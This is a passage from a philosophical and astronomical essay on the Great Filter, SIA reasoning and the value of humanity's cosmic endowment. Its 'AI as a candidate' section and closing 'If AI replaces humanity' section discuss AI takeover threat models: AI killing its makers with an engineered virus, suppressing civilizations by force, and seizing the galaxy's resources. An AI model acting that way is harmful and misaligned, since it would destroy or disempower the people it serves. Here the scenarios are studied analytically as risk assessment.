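The last two columns matter most for human survival. Silence lowers the median chance of life by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but it never lowers the median lifetime of civilizations by much more than half. Suppose, for example, that *p* is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³⁰, and *q* is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 200. With 10²² stars, the higher *p* would fill the sky with visible civilizations at either value of *q*, and the lower *p* would leave it empty. Observing an empty sky therefore shows that *p* is 10⁻³⁰ but leaves *q* as uncertain as before. In general, silence mainly lowers the estimate of whichever factor could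 plausibly have been tiny.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a silent universe is only very weak evidence that humans will soon go extinct. They say this would no longer hold if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilizations that become detectable turned out to be radically uncertain too.

The second condition is more contestable. Their range for that fraction goes no lower than 1 in 100, so the calculation excludes a technology that destroys all but one civilization in a trillion. They argue that such a mechanism would need extreme reliability, and that nobody knows enough about alien societies to assert that one exists. That is a good reason to give it a low probability, but not zero. Suppose someone gives it 5%. If the universe had a 38% chance of being silent anyway, observing silence raises the 5% to about 12%.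 If that chance was only 10%, as in the method based on published estimates, the 5% rises to 34%. The warning is therefore much weaker than Hanson and Bostrom suggested, but how weak depends on how probable an empty universe was to begin with.

The 2021 paper supports the reassuring view with different evidence, the dates of evolutionary transitions. It allows several past steps to be hard, whereas the 2018 calculation puts nearly all of its uncertainty into the origin of life. This matters for Bostrom's worry about Mars, because the difficulty of evolving complex cells and intelligence could explain the silence even if life starts easily. However, the 2021 support is weaker than the published figures suggest. The paper appears to mix up logarithms, and when this is corrected, the four-step calculation gives only about a 15 to 20% probability that the chance of intelligence is below 1 in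 10²⁴. If that probability is used as the chance of a silent universe, the 5% in the example rises to between 20 and 26%.

The factors may also not be independent. Sandberg and colleagues credit Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel with showing that enough correlation would affect the Great Filter argument. The factors could be correlated if life spreads from one star system to its neighbours, or if a gamma-ray burst sterilises a whole region, but the 2018 paper reports only a modest effect in these two cases. Correlation could also arise between *p* and *q*. If the conditions that make intelligence common also make civilizations durable, discovering that *p* is high would be partly good news about *q*, and fossils on Mars would be less ominous.

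### If human existence is evidence

The reasoning so far leaves out SIA. Under SIA, human existence is evidence that civilizations are common, which restores the warning in a stronger form. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that under SIA, much of the Filter therefore lies ahead of humanity.

Hanson retold Katja Grace's example in his post *Very Bad News*. The example has three equally likely worlds with three planets each. In the first, the Filter stops all but one planet before life begins. In the second, it stops all but one before intelligence evolves. In the third, all three planets produce intelligence, and the Filter comes before they can colonise space. The worlds therefore contain one, one and three civilizations at our stage. SIA weights each world by that number, so the probability of the third world rises from one third to three fifths.

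With realistic numbers, the shift is very large. An early Filter with *p* at 10⁻²² and *q* close to 1 predicts about one visible civilization, and so does a late Filter with *p* at 10⁻¹⁰ and *q* at 10⁻¹², so silence cannot distinguish them. But the late Filter implies a trillion times as many civilizations like ours. Someone who started with odds of a million to one against the late Filter would therefore end up with odds of a million to one in its favor.

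Hanson had favoured SIA partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument that humans should expect to be fairly typical in the sequence of all human births, and so should not expect a vast number of future births. SIA cancels this by favouring worlds with more people in total. Grace's *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* shows why the cancellation fails here. The Filter worlds also differ in how many observers are in our position now, and SIA favours the worlds with more of them. Hanson wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk as a result.

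In *SIA won't doom you*, Stuart Armstrong replied that the effect depends on the prior. He imagined two worlds with an early Filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations as the other. If all four are equally likely, SIA favours the two more populous worlds, but the probability of a late Filter stays at one half. With other priors, the probability of an early Filter can rise slightly, for example from 10% to 12%. Grace answered that Armstrong's early-Filter worlds have as many civilizations as the late-Filter ones only because they are larger, and that among worlds of the same size SIA still favours a late Filter. Her answer seems right, since there is no obvious reason for universes with an early Filter to have more planets. Armstrong himself still expected SIA to increase the chance of doom slightly.

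Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out the size of the effect for civilizations that spread between galaxies. Civilizations at our stage appear at a rate *γ*, a fraction *q* of them expand, and they do so at a speed *v*. Expansion fills up space in which new civilizations could have arisen. The number that find themselves where humans are, in empty space at the present time, is therefore proportional to

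*γ* e^(−*γqv*³*s*)

where *s* is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. Nobody knows *γ* to within many orders of magnitude, so they gave it a log-uniform prior, which is proportional to 1/*γ*. Multiplying by this prior and adding up over all values of *γ* leaves 1/(*qv*³*s*). SIA thus divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q* itself. Someone who thought that 50% and 0.5% were equally likely values should become 99% confident in 0.5%. If *q* is the product of several independent risks that every civilization faces, each of them gets the same pessimistic adjustment.

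Engineers might also be able to test one of the formula's predictions. Since SIA divides the probability of each speed by its cube, someone who considers top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% confident in the slower one. If fast interstellar probes come to look practical, this would discredit either SIA or the model, and with it the pessimism about survival. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would cancel the adjustment to speed but not the one to *q*. The adjustment to *q* would disappear only once humanity had begun to expand, too late to help forecast whether it would.

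Another reply uses SIA to argue against Grace's conclusion. A civilization that spread through space could run computer simulations containing far more people in our apparent situation than all the early civilizations combined. SIA would then favour universes in which some civilization expands, and would imply that we are probably simulated. A comment under *Very Bad News* attributes a version of this reply to Carl Shulman and Bostrom. The reply offers little reassurance about our survival, because whoever runs a simulation can end it.

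Accepting SIA therefore undermines the 2021 case for rarity and moves the Filter into the future. If SIA is rejected, the case for rarity is restored and the strongest argument for a late Filter is lost, though other arguments for one may remain. Grace's thesis, whose abstract *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces, examined three rival principles for this kind of reasoning. Two of them reliably implied that people underestimate the risk of extinction, and the third did so only under some assumptions.

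### AI as a candidate

If the Filter lies ahead, it has to be something that nearly every civilization encounters, and AI is an obvious candidate. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposed that civilizations develop superintelligent AI before they can settle other planets, and that this ends them within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable. The AI might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus. At an earlier stage, automated weapons might start a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its AI. Using optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, Garrett estimates that the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times their detectable lifetime in years, which gives one or two at any time. With so few, it is not surprising that radio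 searches have found none.

This explains the lack of radio signals better than the lack of alien settlement. Garrett's figures imply that a new civilization appears in our galaxy about once a century, or roughly 100 million times over 10 billion years. If AI destroyed all but one in a million of them, 100 would have survived, and any of those could have spread across the galaxy long ago.

A more basic objection, from Lewis (2015) in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter*, is that if AI had destroyed many civilizations like ours, we should be able to see those AIs, or they should already have destroyed us. An AI that wiped out its makers would still be there, and could have its own uses for the matter and energy of other stars. Garrett concedes that post-biological civilizations would be especially well suited to exploring space. According to Futurism's *Filter This*, Mark Bailey, another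 proponent of AI as the Filter, warns against signalling our existence because a competitive alien AI might come to Earth for resources. If that is possible, it is hard to explain why none has come.

AI would also make expansion easier. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply in a few hours. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than 0.1% of its age. Ivliev therefore places the Filter before AI can run industry in space on its own. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly argues that self-replicating probes need AI to work, and that a Filter that came after them would not explain the silence.

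AI could still be the Filter if it did not outlast its makers or did not spread. Garrett's nuclear war is one example. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines never become conscious and stop operating once a shrinking population has died out. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* considers AI powerful enough to keep a whole civilization small, by force if necessary. Machines may also have spread too discreetly for anyone to notice, which Ivliev thinks is likely for any that got past the Filter. Any of these could happen to a single civilization, but to explain the silence, one or a mixture of them would have to happen almost every time, because a single exception among millions would be enough to fill the galaxy.

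So AI is a poor candidate for most of the Filter, but this is no evidence that AI is safe. In the calculation with *p* and *q*, an AI that exterminated humanity and then spread through the galaxy would count as a success because it would be visible, regardless of whether that future had any value. And if intelligence is so rare that nobody else has ever built an AI, the sky would look the same whether AI nearly always destroys its makers or hardly ever does.

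Bostrom points out that intelligent life could be extremely improbable and also very unlikely to survive once it has evolved. Suppose someone studies weapons, pathogens and AI and puts the risk of extinction this century at 10%, then raises it to 20% because we have found no sign of other civilizations. Learning that the Great Filter lies in the past would be a reason to go back to 10%, but not to go lower.

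## Whether being alone raises the stakes of human extinction

The rarity of intelligent life does little to change the probability of human extinction, but it may change how much would be lost. The loss depends on what humanity's descendants would have done with the matter and energy within their reach, which longtermists call the cosmic endowment, and on whether anyone else would have used it instead.

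### The cosmic endowment

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. A century's delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that computers could run minds, he also made an estimate based on 10 billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

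Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The physical limits are far wider than one supercluster. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the sphere within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, only one part in 5 billion of the total, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even that much. This supports Bostrom's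 preference for safety over speed. The galaxy and star counts are upper limits, because spacecraft with a top speed of 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. The boundary itself would change if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, does not stay constant.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the far future is so large that our effect on it is the most important feature of our actions today. They use six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?*

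| Extent of civilization | Future lives, biological only | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

In an expected-value calculation, the largest scenario taken at all seriously counts for far more than the others. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as a cautious main estimate and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. Even with 10¹⁴, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives.

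### What being alone adds

These figures assume that the space is available to settle. Bostrom noted that the larger the region counted, the less certain we can be that no other civilization will settle it first. Peter (2007), in a blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, worried instead that people who have not thought carefully about the Fermi paradox may overestimate the chance that others already occupy most of the universe.

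Several people have gone further and argued that being alone makes extinction worse. Sandberg (2013), in *Why do philosophers care whether alien life is out there?*, wrote that if we are alone, "we have a huge moral responsibility", because our failure would leave the universe "empty and meaningless without observers". Ord made a related point in *The Precipice* (2020), that without aliens, only humanity could protect life from harm and help it to flourish on other planets. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea made the claim most directly. In *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an article about their interview with the Cambridge philosopher, they suggest, in their own words rather than Beard's, that the end of our civilization might be the moment when intelligent life "is extinguished for good".

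A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that humanity's future would have been worth *V*. If humans die out, others use a share *s* of what they left behind, and create a fraction *r* of the value that humans would have created with it. The loss is then

*V*(1 − *s* × *r*)

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| What happens to the space humans would have used | *s* | *r* | Loss |
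|---|---|---|---|
| It stays empty | 0 | – | *V* |
| Others use most of it, half as well | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55*V* |
| Others use most of it, equally well | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1*V* |
| Others use most of it but create nothing of value | 0.9 | 0 | *V* |
| Others use most of it and do harm | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.45*V* |

Being alone makes the loss less than twice as large as in the second row, and ten times as large as in the third. These factors are modest when estimates of *V* differ by 31 orders of magnitude. The effect depends on ethics as much as on astronomy. Someone who cares only about human achievements would set *r* at zero, and for them extinction would lose *V* whether or not aliens exist. If aliens would fill space with misery, being alone makes human extinction less bad.

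The formula assumes that value adds up. Sandberg's remark suggests that there may be a separate loss in going from some observers to none, as many people would feel there is when the last speaker of a language dies. In Bold Conjectures' *We may be alone in the universe*, the host similarly writes in notes on an interview with Sandberg that a description of the universe that left humans out would be incomplete. On this view, rarity matters even if *V* is small, but it is hard to say how much.

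Being alone in the galaxy is not enough to make *s* zero. According to Ord, a civilization that starts now could affect some of the same places as us if it is within 33 billion light-years, twice as far as we can reach. That sphere has eight times the volume of the one we can reach and contains roughly 10²² to 10²⁴ stars. If one star in 10²⁰ produces a civilization, we are almost certainly alone in the Milky Way, but the larger sphere could still contain 100 to 10,000 competitors, though some would arise too late to matter. At one in 10²⁴, the expected number falls to between 0.01 and 1. The evidence from evolution supports the first level of rarity much better than the second, since the corrected 2021 calculation gives only a 15 to 20% probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴.

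### If expanding neighbours are on their way

Hard steps do not imply that we are alone. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a few civilizations become "grabby". These civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only where they meet each other. The chance that one has arisen in a given region by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. The number of hard steps largely determines *n*, and the paper's middle estimate of *n* is 6.

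Hanson and his co-authors' main evidence is that humans seem to be early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and advanced life that requires hard steps is much more likely to arise on planets with more time. Unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Hanson and his co-authors propose that expanding civilizations impose a deadline, because a civilization can find the universe empty only if it arises before others fill it. They suggest that we see none of these civilizations because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so those starting from most of the places where we could see them coming would already have reached us.

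"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Intelligence is therefore very rare in this model too, but not so rare that we are alone in the universe.

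In their 2021 paper, Bonsall and his colleagues suggest instead that we don't live around a long-lived red dwarf because the planets there are unsuitable for complex life. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's. Still, if astronomers found red-dwarf planets to be barren, humans would no longer look so early, and the main reason to believe in grabby civilizations would be gone. Hanson's model also can't show that such civilizations exist, because it estimates how often they arise by treating our date as typical of the dates when they begin, which makes sense only if there are others.

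Expansion might also be invisible to us, as Ivliev suggests. Ord describes how a civilization could hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from there can no longer leave the region the civilization will settle. In that case, others may already own part of the endowment.

Neighbours would make human extinction a smaller loss in two ways. They would take over what humans left, probably most of it, since they would arrive within about 2 billion years and many stars burn for trillions. They would also limit humanity's share even if humans survived. Ord's 20 billion galaxies are roughly 700 to 200,000 times as many as a grabby civilization ends up with. For anyone who expects humanity to spread between galaxies, this second effect is much larger than the first and is the best argument that being alone greatly raises the stakes. It makes no difference to someone who thinks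 humans will never leave the Milky Way.

### Objections to the size of the loss

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes the future less valuable to protect, because humanity would probably not live to enjoy most of it. Suppose the risk is *h* in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − *h*)*v* + (1 − *h*)²*v* + … = *v*(1 − *h*)/*h*

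At 10% a century, this is nine centuries' worth of value. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to ten. The gain is one century's worth whatever *h* is, so removing a century of risk isn't worth more when the risk is higher. Growth in the value of each century increases the gain, but not enough to restore the astronomical numbers. If that value grew with the cube of time, as it might for a civilization that spreads outward at a constant speed, removing a 10% risk this century would be worth about 5,400 times the value of the first century.

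The usual reply is that the danger will pass. If the risk is 10% this century and one in 100,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk adds an expected 10,000 centuries. Ord gives a reason to expect such a fall: settlements around many stars could survive disasters that destroy one of them. But distance is little protection against a hostile AI that can also travel. Greaves and MacAskill's method works even if there is only a small chance that the danger will pass, since a 1% chance of gaining 10,000 centuries is still an expected gain of 100. The case then relies on unlikely scenarios with enormous benefits, however, and they acknowledge that it may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

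In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, one contributor considers Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid example a sufficient answer to another of Thorstad's papers. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that with 10¹⁸ future lives, $100 spent on finding asteroids adds 0.3 expected lives, while $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the asteroid figure drops to 0.00003, far below the nets. A constant 10% risk of extinction per century, with 10 billion lives per century, would leave only about 10¹¹ future lives, so the example does not answer the argument about continuing risk. By their figures, $100 spent on AI safety would still add about 0.1 expected lives with 10¹¹ future lives, four times as many as the nets, but they concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the cost estimates behind this.

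A second objection is that possible people have no claim to exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Bostrom accepts that, on this view, extinction would be terrible but comparable with other great tragedies such as world poverty, because it would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person's life. Being alone would not make extinction worse, because the billions of empty galaxies contain nobody who has lost anything. Bostrom replies that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from settling space. That would make their survival more valuable, but would also give them a reason to settle space quickly.

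Person-affecting views have a well-known difficulty. If a society uses up its resources, life may be much worse for its descendants, but the policy also changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people who live in the poorer future would otherwise never have existed, so the policy is worse for none of them, yet most people still think it is wrong. Hear This Idea recounts that shortly before his death, the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that existing can be good for someone even if it is not better for them than not existing. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek have used this idea to argue that extinction would be wrong even on a person-affecting view. Critics consider it a verbal trick. If it works, people with person-affecting views could also count empty galaxies as a loss.

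The third objection is that *V* might be negative. The podcast's hosts accept that if most future lives were not worth living, it might be best to avoid that future. They are optimistic because democracy has spread, child mortality has fallen and technology could eliminate much suffering. But those trends concern humans, and factory farming has grown over the same period. A civilization that spreads through space might keep animals, or create digital workers whose welfare nobody protects. If intelligent life is rare, the harm would be greater, because no other civilization would limit how far this one spread. This is a strong reason to care about what kind of civilization expands, as well as whether one does. It doesn't justify welcoming extinction, which would kill everyone alive and end any chance of doing better.

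### Natural and human-made extinction

Bonsall has also worked on the probability of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the natural extinction rate from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual rate of natural extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is probably lower. At one in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* gives a stricter limit of one in 870,000.

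Nobody can observe their own extinction, so our survival could mislead us about extinction rates, through the same selection effect that shapes the argument for rarity. The three authors tested this by assuming that early humans needed a further step, such as language or science, before they could study their past. If extinction usually came within a thousand years, the few lineages that reached that step would have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. Ours is long, so high extinction rates remain unlikely. If the step is a single event that could happen at any time, correcting for the selection effect changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if the step needs a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

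One in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% a century, so removing every natural risk for a century would save at most about a thousandth of *V*. Our record of survival puts no such limit on the risk from engineered pandemics, nuclear war or AI, because our ancestors never faced them. That is why people who accept the cosmic-endowment argument mostly work on human-made risks. Being alone does not change this ranking, because it makes an asteroid strike and an engineered plague worse by the same factor.

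Estimates of the risk from AI are much less reliable. Greaves and MacAskill cited expert estimates of 1 to 10% for an existential catastrophe, but used 0.1% over the coming century to be conservative. They relied on two surveys, published in 2008 and 2018, each with a median of 5%. Both surveys predate current AI systems, so they are weak evidence about the risk today.

### If AI replaces humanity

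A pandemic that killed everyone would leave Earth's share of the universe unused, at least until another civilization arrived. But an AI that eliminated or suppressed humans might use it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so such an AI could go on to settle the stars and create a vast workforce of other AIs. They suggest that the value of this future would depend considerably on the ruling AI's goals, and that the welfare of the AI workers would matter morally if they were conscious.

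The formula can treat the AI as the replacement, with *s* close to 1 even if there are no aliens. If the AI created lives as good as those humans would have created, *r* would be close to 1 and little long-term value would be lost, though the formula doesn't count the catastrophe of killing billions of people. If neither the AI nor anything it built was conscious, *r* would be zero for anyone who thinks value requires experience. If it ran an enormous population of suffering workers, *r* would be negative and the result would be worse than an empty universe. Greaves and MacAskill note that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness, but this doesn't show that any particular AI would be conscious or that its life would go well.

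Being alone makes human extinction in a pandemic worse, but not a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value and keeps other civilisations out of the space it holds. If we have no neighbours, the loss is *V* in both cases. If we have neighbours who would use 90% of humanity's share half as well as we would, the loss from a pandemic is only 0.55*V*. The loss from the AI takeover is still *V*, and could be greater if the AI also took galaxies that would have been theirs.
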